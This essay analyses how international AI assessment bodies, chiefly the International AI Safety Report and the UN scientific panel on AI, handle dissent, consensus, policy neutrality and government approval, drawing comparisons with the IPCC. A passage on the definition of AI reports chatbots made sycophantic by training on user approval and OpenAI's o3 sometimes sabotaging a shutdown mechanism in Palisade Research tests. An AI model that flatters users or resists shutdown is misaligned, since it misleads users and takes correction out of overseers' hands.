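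In his first note, Seoighe objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the writers described the future of AI as open, but thought their language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could reduce the report's impact on policymakers.

In the second, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the flow of information, and to cover regulation as well as technical solutions. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments carried out before companies develop and deploy a system, and called the absence of these assessments a significant omission.

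The first note may have had some effect. The opening pages of the 2025 edition include a statement, absent from the same part of the interim edition, that AI helps people and organisations to be more effective most of the time, in most applications. However, requests from other reviewers may have prompted the addition. The second note had less lasting effect. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had narrowed the scope to emerging risks and left human rights and fairness largely to other assessments.

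Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition lists a section on differing views in its table of contents. The UK government reports that the Chair and writers considered all feedback on the 2025 edition and included it "where needed". The nominees may have been satisfied with the result or may have decided that a note wasn't worth the trouble. Paragraph 33 also allows footnotes, so the lack of an appendix does not prove that everyone agreed.

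### What readers learn from a dissent without reasons

Seoighe's first note does not identify a passage or dispute a finding, so readers cannot tell whether he thought the report overstated any risk. He complained about the tone because he thought policymakers might conclude that nothing would help. Pouget and colleagues quote this complaint when they discuss the report's focus on risks rather than benefits. The quoted words can naturally be read that way, but that was not the reason he gave.

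At least he gave a reason that outsiders can check. *Appealing to Fear* (Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of more than a hundred papers on frightening messages, many of them about health. The messages generally influenced people's attitudes and behaviour, and worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger. This is some evidence against the idea that a negative tone backfires, but it supports Seoighe's point about hopelessness. Most participants were not ministers, so these findings may not apply to the Safety Report.

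A dissent note that read only "Member X disagrees with the section on loss of control" would be much less useful than one that gave reasons. Readers would know who disagreed but would have to guess why, and if the member was a government's nominee, they would probably guess a political motive. They also couldn't tell whether the member thought the section overstated or understated the risk.

A good note of dissent would need only a paragraph. The dissenter would quote the sentence she rejects, propose a replacement, cite her evidence and describe a result that would change her mind. The Chair would reply underneath. If the dissenter had no evidence, readers would notice, which would discourage members from objecting merely to please their governments.

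### When agreement is evidence of truth

An official who cannot judge the research on AI and cyberattacks may hope to rely on the fact that 40 experts agree about it. This is reasonable if they agree because the evidence led them there. The argument has four premises:

1. The members are competent, so evidence tends to move them towards the right answer.
2. They judged the evidence independently before they heard one another's conclusions.
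3. They held varied views at the start.
4. Neither pressure nor a shared interest explains why they now agree.

If all four hold, the agreement is good evidence that the claim is true, because so many different people are unlikely to have made the same mistake separately.

A simple example shows how much depends on the premises. Suppose the official starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the panel would endorse 80% of such claims when they are true and 10% when they are false. The panel's endorsement then raises her probability that the claim is true from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If deadlines and deference would lead the panel to endorse 60% of false claims instead, her probability rises only to 57%. If the panel would endorse true and false claims equally often, her probability stays at 50%.

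The second premise is the hardest to establish for the UN Panel. Its members wrote the text together over many online meetings, and they have not published any individual judgements from before the discussion. The Panel could easily collect and publish such judgements by using the Delphi method, which researchers have used since the 1950s. Experts first answer alone and anonymously, then see a summary of the answers and may revise their own. If 22 of 40 members accepted a claim in the first round and 38 in the last, readers would know that at least 16 members had changed their minds. A good argument or a forceful colleague could have persuaded them, so they should explain why they changed their minds.

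The third premise holds up better, although members from many countries can still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same few laboratories. Support for the fourth is mixed. Members had a short deadline, and Maria Ressa's remark about building "toward the center" suggests that some wording came from bargaining. Compromise wording shows what two camps could accept, but it may not be what either considers the best description of the facts.

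If a premise is false, the claim may still be true, but the official can't infer much from the agreement and needs someone she trusts to look at the evidence.

In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller makes a similar argument. Researchers may agree because they share a bias or want to present a united front against an opponent, so outsiders should ask whether shared knowledge best explains the agreement. Miller proposes that it probably does when three conditions are met. *Social calibration* means that the researchers use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. *Apparent consilience of evidence* means that the conclusion seems to rest on several kinds of evidence, obtained by different methods. *Social diversity* means that people of different backgrounds and interests share the conclusion.

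Calibration is easy to overlook. Two members may both accept that "AI agents pose a risk of loss of control", one because she expects ordinary software faults to spread quickly, the other because he expects systems to deceive their operators. Without fixed terms for probability, they may not notice that they disagree about what is likely to happen.

The UN Panel's findings differ in how well they meet Miller's second condition. Surveys, company data and counts of computing facilities all indicate that rich countries have more access to AI than poor ones. The claim that nobody can reliably control highly autonomous systems draws on laboratory tests, a few incidents and theoretical arguments. Agreement on the first claim is therefore more informative than the same level of agreement on the second would be, but a single disclaimer about broad consensus covers both.

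### Whether a panel should aim for consensus

Members who write a joint text have to deal with each other's objections, which they could avoid by writing separate chapters. A joint text also makes it harder for a government to pick the one expert who supports what it already wanted to do. And a busy minister can act on one clear statement more easily than on 40 opinions.

John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that a group's authority depends on the quality of its deliberation rather than on unanimity. They say a minority that the majority cannot dismiss improves deliberation, because the majority then has to defend its position. If a panel treats unanimity as the goal, members feel pressure to hide their remaining doubts, and the public gets a false picture of what experts think.

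They instead recommend "deliberative acceptance", in which members agree to let a position stand as the group's because they discussed it fairly, even though some still think it is wrong. The group openly reports this disagreement. A member who doubts the sentence about break-ins could accept it as the panel's finding without pretending to believe it.

The main worry about this proposal is that interested parties will exploit any published dissent, as tobacco companies did for decades. *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (2014), by Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen, offers some evidence that dissent does harm. In a survey experiment in the United States, even a modest amount of disagreement among scientists reduced support for environmental policy.

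But that finding does not show that the public was wrong to react. If a quarter of the experts doubt a claim, people should probably be less confident in it. Concealed doubt can also leak, and a company that wanted to discredit a report would gain far more from an email in which a member said she had been silenced than from a footnote readers had already seen. Beatty and Moore have the better argument when a substantial minority has reasons for its dissent, though a short note is enough for a lone dissenter who has none.

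### Whether consensus understates danger

Critics often accuse panels that seek consensus of playing down danger. Pouget and colleagues mention the accusation that the IPCC made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. In their 2026 paper on AI risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues write that the IPCC's consensus-based structure left it open to pressure from governments that prefer low risk estimates, and that its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change. They do not test this claim or cite a source for it.

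The best-known case is sea level. In 2007, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because the IPCC found too little published research on it. The summary disclosed this and added that the upper figures would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if the flow increased in line with temperature, and that even larger values were possible. But the highest number in the table was 59, compared with 88 in the previous report, from 2001, so a hurried reader could conclude that the danger had shrunk.

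In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues used this case to argue that the drive for consensus leads assessors to set aside uncertainties about poorly understood processes. They thought the IPCC had by then established that warming was real, and that policymakers now needed to hear about the extreme possibilities that consensus tends to leave out. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Oppenheimer broadened the argument in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013). They found that IPCC authors had underpredicted several important changes and, less often, overpredicted others. They blamed the underprediction on the norms of science more than on politics, arguing that researchers value restraint and fear looking alarmist, so they lean towards the less dramatic estimate.

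Measurements partly support them. Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Anny Cazenave reported in *Comparing Climate Projections to Observations up to 2011* (2012) that the sea had been rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, compared with 2 in the IPCC's best estimates. But they found that temperatures had closely followed the projections.

Other evidence points the other way. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3 °C per decade if emissions continued unchecked. The world has since warmed by roughly 0.2 °C per decade, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than assumed. The 2007 assessment that gave the sea-level range also contained the false claim about Himalayan glaciers, which exaggerated the danger. *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era* (2025), by Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues, examines a mid-1990s projection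 that the sea would rise by about 8 centimetres over the following 30 years. It rose by about 9. The projection's figure for the loss from ice sheets was more than 2 centimetres too low, so its figure for at least one other contribution must have been too high.

It is also doubtful that consensus caused the omission in 2007. In *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012), O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed people involved and found that an earlier consensus about the West Antarctic ice sheet had broken down. New observations had undermined the old models, and the way the IPCC had chosen and organised its authors made it harder for them to agree on a replacement. They left the ice sheet's possible acceleration out of the range because they had no consensus on it.

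This suggests that the main danger is publishing no number because assessors cannot agree on one. The IPCC handled the problem better in 2021, when it gave a likely range for sea level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres.

The two AI bodies could understate or overstate the risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to present the risks of their systems conservatively, and company employees sit on the UN Panel and review the Safety Report. But several leading members of both bodies have warned about catastrophic AI for years, and the only published dissent about tone was that it was too negative.

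Omission is a more predictable problem. Participants in the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues noted that a risk model covering only some of the ways a disaster could happen gives a lower bound on the total risk. A panel that adds up only the scenarios all its members accept also produces a lower bound. That can be good enough for deciding which safeguard to work on first, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe, because a government then needs to know how high the risk could plausibly be.

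### Thirty members at 1% and ten at 20%

Suppose 40 members estimate the chance that AI enables a certain kind of attack by 2030. Thirty put it at 1% and ten at 20%. In the earlier example, a precaution with a burden of 1 against a harm of 50 was worth taking if the probability was above 2%. Three common ways of combining the estimates give three different answers.

| Published figure | Value | Above 2%? |
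|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle estimate) | 1% | No |
| Geometric mean (the 40th root of all the estimates multiplied together) | 2.1% | Barely |
| Mean (the ordinary average) | 5.75% | Yes |

The mean is (30 × 1 + 10 × 20)/40, or 5.75%. Nobody on the panel believes that figure, and a minister who saw only the mean might imagine 40 experts clustered around it. The median hides the minority completely, since it would still be 1% if the ten had said 90%. In the IPCC's scheme, "very unlikely" covers everything up to 10%, so the phrase fits all three figures in the table but not the 20% estimate held by a quarter of the panel.

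The figures also depend on who was appointed. If five of the thirty were replaced by people who agree with the ten, the mean would rise to 8.1% and the median would stay at 1%. If 21 members held the higher estimate, the median would rise to 20%. The panel's 40 members are not a random sample of the field, so none of these numbers represents what experts in general believe.

The panel should therefore publish the split and explain it. It could write: "Thirty of our members put the chance at about 1% and ten at about 20%. The ten expect that attackers will be able to run capable models on their own computers by 2028; most of the others do not." A minister can then ask her own advisers about that question. She can also see that the disagreement is about attackers' access to models, so another study of how much damage an attack would do is unlikely to settle it.

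A panel that disagrees about the probability of an attack may still agree on which countermeasures would work best. Jackson and colleagues observe that two risk models can give very different estimates of the damage and still rank the countermeasures in the same order. Similarly, panel members on both sides might think that screening orders for synthetic DNA would prevent more attacks than filtering a chatbot's answers. They could report that as a joint finding without settling on a probability of attack.

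### The criticism that the UN Panel smoothed over disagreement

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) want the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to record disagreement much more. The Panel describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements", but the critics write that it instead presented "a smoothed broad consensus". They consider disagreement normal among 40 experts from different disciplines and regions, and think such a panel is valuable because it can make contested questions visible.

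They slightly misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that each of the 40 members rejects something. The actual sentence only says that members don't have to endorse everything. Their main point still holds, since readers can't tell which findings the members disputed.

The report's treatment of jobs supports them. The members attributed the conflict between the American and Danish studies to national institutions, which turned an open scientific question into a finding everyone could accept. Ressa's account of the negotiations suggests the members also know which findings were the most contested, and a list of those would have fit on half a page.

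The members' short deadline is a partial excuse. Recording who disagreed with whom could also have done harm, because journalists would probably have treated a Chinese or American member's scientific doubts as their government's position.

Tucker and colleagues propose, among other changes, that the members state how much agreement counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions. Where there is no consensus, the report would present the competing views and the basis for each, using calibrated language to show how strong the evidence is. Tucker and colleagues note that the members could do all this on their own authority.

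Presenting the competing views would help readers most. The members should also state how many of them hold each view, to avoid false balance. They could leave out names unless a dissenter wants to sign. This would protect individuals from pressure at home, and a government could still see, for example, that ten of the 40 members consider an attack twenty times as likely as their colleagues do.

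## Policy neutrality and the role of governments

Experts who agree on how likely an attack is may still disagree about what governments should do to prevent it. Both AI bodies leave that decision to governments. Under paragraph 11 of the 2024 rules, reports "will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations". Policy neutrality here means that the writers neither tell governments what to do nor present the evidence in a way that favours one policy. The sentence "governments should license frontier models" would break the ban on recommendations. A chapter that described the costs of licensing but left out the benefits would not be neutral either, even if it made no recommendation.

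The UN General Assembly asked its panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This wording also rules out recommendations and adds a requirement that reports be useful, but it does not mention neutrality. Both versions resemble the IPCC's principles, under which authors stay neutral on policy but may assess facts relevant to particular policies. The UK government (2024) said practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired its rules.

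Assessors can be useful without prescribing policy if they write conditional statements, such as "If a government wants to halve this risk, these two measures would do it, at this cost." Readers can accept such a statement even if they don't want to halve the risk. In 2018, after governments had adopted the aim of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, the IPCC reported that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 to meet that aim with little or no overshoot. Governments have not agreed on a comparable target for AI, so assessors would have to choose the aims themselves or report against several.

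Governments also disagree about how far the UN Panel should go. *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (UN Transcripts, 2026), an automatic transcript, records the discussion when the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". India aligned itself with that statement, but India and Switzerland both warned the members against prescribing policy. The EU and the UK asked how the members would convey a clear need for action without exceeding their mandate. Bengio answered that the panel makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it. Ressa agreed that policy was the governments' job, but added, "we recommend, but you must create and implement policies".

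A few sentences in the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are closer to Ressa's version. The report says that a global fund for AI, which the Secretary-General had proposed, "may help", and it calls a UN-based platform for dialogue "one promising option". These endorsements are mild, but both ideas would give the UN a larger role, and the report does not compare the fund with other ways to raise the money. It also describes a "balanced approach" to AI governance as one that combines binding law with voluntary measures, which makes a purely voluntary approach unbalanced by definition. The report admits elsewhere that there is little evidence on how well any of these instruments work, so the panel had little basis for preferring a mixture.

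### Comparing safeguards

A chapter on safeguards can help people choose between them only if it compares them. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 100 of them dangerous, and researchers have tested two filters.

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests answered | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless requests refused | 40,000 | 5,000 |

The strict filter stops 15 more dangerous requests and refuses 35,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,300 for each extra dangerous request it stops. Assessors can report these figures and remain neutral. They may also estimate what a dangerous reply could lead to, which is often the most useful thing they can tell a government. But if they call the strict filter "better", they have decided how many students and nurses may go without an answer to prevent one dangerous reply.

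Members of the UN Panel compare proprietary, open-weight and open-source models in a similar table. They rate the ability of a proprietary model's developer to prevent misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient". "Maximum" ranks the developers' control and could be a finding, but "insufficient" depends on how much misuse is tolerable, which the members do not specify. They could instead have reported how often people still get round the safeguards.

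The choice of options also matters. If a chapter compares three filters but never mentions delaying a model's release, readers may assume that release is inevitable. In *Cartography of Pathways* (2015), Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's work on limiting warming, and Martin Kowarsch recommend that assessors map several policy paths and describe the aims, costs and side effects of each. They doubt that facts and values can be fully separated, so they want assessors to show how the conclusions depend on values. This takes longer than recommending one path, but it is more honest because readers can see the values behind the comparison.

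### Which risks come first

Any order of topics gives some of them more prominence, so no order would have satisfied every government. In June, India asked the UN Panel's members to give opportunities as much attention as risks, while France urged them not to be afraid to sound the alarm. South Korea wanted governance driven by evidence rather than fear, and Russia wanted the focus on digital inequality.

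The members open their executive summary by promising to avoid undue optimism or pessimism. They call the potential benefits "enormous" and the risks "considerable". According to UN News (2026), however, Bengio stressed at the report's release that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. His statement contains no policy recommendation, but a minister who heard only that statement would get a different impression from one who read the summary.

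Giving benefits and risks equal space, as India proposed, would not make the report neutral either. It would misrepresent the evidence if the evidence were much stronger for one than for the other. A better solution is to choose an ordering criterion before writing and publish it. Ordering by strength of evidence might put abusive AI-generated images first, while ordering by the worst possible outcome would put loss of control first. Choosing a criterion still involves a value judgement, but readers can see it and reorder the list themselves.

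### The definition of AI

Even the definition of AI can affect whom readers hold responsible. Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, compares four official definitions in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026). Salvaggio argues that the UN Panel's members, in trying to be neutral, left out the people who build the systems.

| Definition | Objectives | Design |
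|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| UN Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

According to the UN Panel, AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and modern ones learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio objects that this wording presents a system as something that simply exists. He thinks governments that rely on the report will ask what AI does and forget to ask who chose the training data, set the objectives and released the product. He points out that the Panel writes of chatbots that have "developed" sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, although companies trained and released those chatbots. He wants the Panel to follow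 the IPCC, which regularly reports that human activity causes global warming.

He is right about sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much, and traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' ratings of answers. "Developers trained chatbots on users' approval, which made some of them sycophantic" is more informative than the Panel's wording and just as neutral, since naming a cause is not the same as making a recommendation.

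His case against the definition itself is weaker. Computer scientists have used these terms for decades. Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook, for example, defines machine learning as improvement through "experience", which can mean data. The OECD dropped "human-defined" from its definition because a system's objectives can be implicit in its rules or training data. The EU AI Act's definition doesn't mention people either, but the Act separately defines the companies that provide and use AI systems and imposes duties on them. A government can therefore hold developers responsible even if its definition of AI leaves them out.

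Salvaggio also exaggerates when he calls the people responsible "effectively absent" from the report. The Panel reports that companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and concludes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Salvaggio attributes models' lies to developers whose prompts allowed for lying. This explains some experiments, but in 2025 tests by the American non-profit Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's training presumably produced this behaviour, but nobody had asked for it. A good assessment has to report both points, because a company can be responsible for behaviour that it did not intend and cannot yet prevent.

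The Panel could meet most of his objection by adding one sentence to the definition: "People design these systems, choose their training data and decide whether to release them." The comparison with the IPCC supports his objection less than it seems to. IPCC authors name humanity as the cause of warming, but when they broke emissions down by groups of countries in 2014, governments cut the figures from the summary.

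### What governments do in each body

Governments had that power because they approve the IPCC's summaries. They have less power in other bodies, such as the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly founded in 1955.

| Body | Before the experts write | While they write | When they finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Agree on the outline, nominate experts | Comment on drafts | Approve the summary line by line |
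| IPBES (biodiversity) | Help to set the scope and outline | Comment on drafts | Approve the summary, typically in less detail |
| UNSCEAR (radiation) | Commission reports, supply data | Review drafts | Do not approve; acknowledge reports in General Assembly resolutions |
| Safety Report | Nominate advisers | Advisers comment on drafts | Do not approve; advisers may add dissent notes |
| UN Panel | Appoint the members | Do not review drafts | Do not approve; question the co-chairs up to twice a year |

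IPBES's written procedures, like the IPCC's, require a line-by-line discussion, but Pouget and colleagues report that governments usually examine the IPBES text less closely. They say UNSCEAR can manage without approval because radiation science is fairly stable, only 31 countries belong to the committee, and its scientists stay away from safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology. An AI panel has none of these advantages, and Pouget and colleagues think UNSCEAR's model would suit AI less well.

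The General Assembly nevertheless gave governments even less influence over the UN Panel's text than they have over UNSCEAR's. Governments have no formal role between the appointment of the members and the finished report. At the June briefing, twelve days before publication, they heard an outline of the chapters. Bengio told the Assembly that each member could either sign off at the end or have a disagreement stated in the report, and that nobody had chosen to state one. He also said that no member could veto the majority view.

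### How governments approve an IPCC summary

An approval session takes about a week on paper and often longer in practice. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The authors draft the summary from their chapters. Governments send written comments, and the authors revise the draft.
2. Delegates and authors meet, with the scientists who co-chair the working group presiding. A sentence appears on a screen.
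3. Any delegation can ask for a change. The authors explain whether the new wording agrees with the chapters, and reject it if it does not.
4. If delegates cannot agree, the co-chairs send the sentence to a smaller group, usually led by one delegate from a developed and one from a developing country. Authors attend to check the science.
5. The group brings back a compromise. If nobody objects, the co-chair bangs a gavel and moves on. If somebody does, the delegates may drop the sentence or record the objection in a footnote.
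6. After the last sentence and figure, governments accept the full report as a whole, without debating its lines. The authors then correct the chapters wherever they are inconsistent with the summary.

Delegates can therefore weaken or delete a true sentence much more easily than they can insert a false one. They also need stamina, because sessions can overrun. The March 2023 session on the IPCC's latest synthesis report ended two days late, after some delegates from developing countries had already left.

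### The emissions figures of 2014

The best-known conflict over approval took place in Berlin in April 2014, over the IPCC's report on limiting climate change. Draft figures grouped countries' emissions by income and showed that growth since 2000 had been fastest in upper-middle-income countries, including China. The 1992 climate convention instead divides countries into developed and developing ones and expects more of the developed ones. Governments were about to negotiate a new agreement in Paris, and some developing countries feared that a new grouping would shift duties onto them. After long arguments, delegates cut the figures by country group and much of the related text. The chapters and the longer technical summary kept the data.

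The section on international cooperation also shrank. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter it summarized, complained in an open letter that delegates had removed almost 75% of its text. He said governments could agree only by deleting whatever made any of them uncomfortable, and he called the result a summary *by* policymakers rather than for them.

Other participants assessed the dispute in *Science* that July. In *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries* (2014), David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regretted the loss of the figures and called for better research on how to group countries. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha were more sympathetic to the objectors, arguing in *Political Implications of Data Presentation* (2014) that a seemingly technical choice about how to present data can favour one side in a negotiation. In *Mapmakers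 and Navigators, Facts and Values* (2014), Edenhofer and Jan Minx defended the cooperation between scientists and governments. They had run the working group, so they had a stake in its reputation.

Dubash and his colleagues have a point, because recent growth in emissions draws attention to China, emissions per person to rich countries, and total emissions since 1850 to Europe and the United States. But all three measures are accurate, which is a reason to print them all, and the delegates printed none. The cuts left ministers without a short, prominent account of who emits what. They also gave governments a summary they could all approve a year before the Paris negotiations, although nobody can show that this helped the negotiations.

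An AI panel would face the same problem. The UN Panel's members write that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. They also count 59 notable American models that year and 35 Chinese ones, a ratio of less than two to one. A government would prefer the first comparison if it wanted to play down China's progress and the second if it wanted to stress it. The members could include both because no government had to approve the text.

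### The bargaining over the UN Panel

Developing countries had wanted more influence than this. They sought a link through which governments could guide the UN Panel on administration and governance, but richer countries refused. Oweke reports that developing countries also wanted a larger role in nominating experts. At the June briefing, Ressa connected their position to dependence on systems they did not build, cannot inspect and do not control. If such a country cannot check a finding itself, a role in the process is one of the few ways it can make sure somebody examines its problems.

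The negotiators agreed more easily that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. They also tried to protect it from the UN, whose agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations. Governments did not want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat alone, so they tried to involve the other agencies that work on AI.

India's representative recalled at the briefing that the General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus in August 2025. But in February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not take part. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United Nations records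 that the Group of 77 and China regretted that a vote had been called.

### The American position

The United States had asked for the vote and argued that the Panel overreached the UN's mandate, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. This was consistent with earlier American policy. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The Panel has no such control, but American officials apparently saw it as a step toward it. No American representative spoke at the June briefing.

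The United States is also missing from the advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, although a Commerce Department official served on the Expert Advisory Panel for the previous edition. Bengio and colleagues do not explain whether the United States refused to nominate anyone, withdrew or missed a deadline. *Time* magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed. The Commerce Department did not answer the magazine's questions, so it is unclear whether American officials objected to something in the text or to international assessments in general.

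The report probably lost little knowledge through the US government's absence, since American researchers and companies contributed anyway. The more serious loss is political, because the government with the most power over those companies has no representative who helped shape the report or has reason to defend it.

### Whether involvement buys acceptance

The usual argument for involving governments is that they will accept findings they helped to produce. Pouget and colleagues, who recommended an IPCC-style process for the UN, add that the discussions are valuable because the same officials later take part in other negotiations. *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (2016), by Katharine Mach and colleagues, found that summaries generally became longer during approval, partly because authors added explanations and examples, so the 2014 cuts were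 not typical. Some of these researchers had helped to run one of the IPCC's working groups.

Governments do not always accept a report they have approved. They approved the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming in October 2018, but two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" it and would only take note of it. In January 2026, President Trump ordered American withdrawal from both the IPCC and IPBES, even though the United States had been able to contest every line of their summaries. A similar right over the UN Panel's text would probably not have won over an administration that objects to the UN dealing with AI at all. It might have done more for developing countries, which wanted to take part but never asked for a veto.

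The counterargument is that government involvement makes findings less believable. At the IPCC, this problem is mostly limited to omissions. Authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, so readers have good reason to trust what a summary includes, but a topic's absence does not mean it is unimportant. Readers can also compare the summary with the chapters, which is how outsiders know what delegates removed in 2014. Nominees to the Safety Report have far less power, but because their comments remain private, their role may damage trust more than the larger, visible role of IPCC delegates.

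Requiring governments to approve AI safety assessments by consensus would do more harm than good, because the United States and China could each block any sentence about their own companies. If the United States did not take part, only China's companies would have that protection. Governments could instead submit signed comments on a draft, and the experts would respond publicly and be free to reject them.

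Governments can also help to choose the questions, as they do at the IPCC and IPBES. The UN Panel's members plan to take the results of the Global Dialogue into account and are ready to accept new tasks from member states. This restores some of the link that developing countries wanted, and it need not threaten the Panel's independence as long as the experts alone decide the answers. In June, for example, Bangladesh asked how the Panel would address the jobs that AI may displace in industries such as garment-making and freelancing. If the members take up that question, Bangladeshi officials will have a reason to read the answer even if they do not like it.

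## Speed against thorough review

To answer Bangladesh's question about garment workers, the UN Panel's members would have to find relevant studies and people who know the industry, agree on a text and let outsiders criticise it. They would also have to finish by May 2027, when their first full annual report is expected to inform the next Global Dialogue, according to CADE, an alliance of civil society groups. Openness, transparency, inclusivity and careful use of evidence all take time, so a panel that spends more time on one usually has less for the others.

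By rough estimate, thorough review quickly uses up the time available. A round of expert review at the IPCC usually lasts about eight weeks. The UN Panel's members had 17 weeks between their first meeting and the release of their preliminary report, so two such rounds would have left them one week to write it. If 40 members each speak for three minutes about a sentence, the discussion takes two hours. One person who spent an hour checking each of the report's 386 references would need about ten weeks. If each written reply to a review comment took ten minutes, the IPCC's last physical science report would have required about 55 hours of replies from each author.

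Panels can save time by working in parallel. Bengio explained to the General Assembly in June how the UN Panel did this, according to UN Transcripts. Members chose among seven working groups, and everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. After a retreat in Madrid in April, a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group took over urgent editing. Most members had two or three meetings a week. But few people can check the whole text when its parts come together in the last weeks. The discrepancies between the executive summary and the main text, such as the tenfold increase in data that became a tenfold increase in discoveries, are typical of that stage.

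A deadline also affects which findings members keep. Ressa told the same meeting that, because 40 people had to agree, governments would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If time runs out, members will tend to weaken or drop the most contested findings first, even though some of them may be the most important.

### Publication cycles compared

| Assessment | Time taken | Review before publication |
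|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Six to seven years for a full cycle | Two rounds of expert review, government comments, line-by-line approval of the summary |
| IPBES | About three years | Experts and governments comment on drafts; governments approve the summary |
| Safety Report, full editions | About a year | In 2026: outside specialists, then the Expert Advisory Panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society |
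| Safety Report, short updates | October and November 2025, between full editions | The 2024 rules do not require any |
| UN Panel, preliminary report | About three months, with one three-day meeting and over 60 online | Members only, as far as is known |

The first two durations come from Oweke; Pouget and colleagues put the IPCC's cycle at five to seven years. Both figures make the IPCC look slower than it is, because a cycle produces several reports. Its 2021 report on physical science took just over three years, from the first meeting of its authors in June 2018 to publication in August 2021. It covered only studies that journals had accepted by the end of January 2021, so even its newest evidence was six months old when it came out. That delay hardly matters for a century of temperature records, but it would matter a great deal for AI.

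Outsiders probably did not review the UN text. Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describe only their own meetings in their account of how they wrote it. Twelve days before publication, Bengio was still telling governments that the members might "potentially" set up a way to consult experts outside the panel. Individual members may have shown passages to colleagues informally, but nobody can check the outcome.

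The members will find it harder to defend skipping outside review next time. In early October 2026, about 30 weeks remained until the Global Dialogue in May. One eight-week round of open review would leave them about 22 weeks to write, reply and revise, which is more than they had for the whole preliminary report.

### How quickly a finding goes out of date

The 2026 Safety Report shows how quickly a finding can age. In February, it reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By May, the longest time horizon that METR had measured at an 80% success rate was about three hours. The report's sentence was still literally true, but an official who read it in May would have pictured small repairs to a program when agents could already do half a day's work.

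The real change was probably smaller than sixfold. METR's 80% figure of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which matches the Safety Report's claim, came from its original set of tasks. The May figure came from a larger set, after METR had also corrected its statistical model. The two models came out about four and a half months apart. At METR's fastest estimated growth rate, doubling every 89 days, the 80% horizon would have grown from 27 minutes to about 77 in that time. The remaining gap may be due partly to the different tests, partly to chance, and partly to an unusually capable model. Nobody can separate these without running both models on the same version of the tests.

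The half-hour figure was roughly current when the report appeared and went out of date afterwards, as any figure in an annual report would, so a faster review would not have solved the problem.

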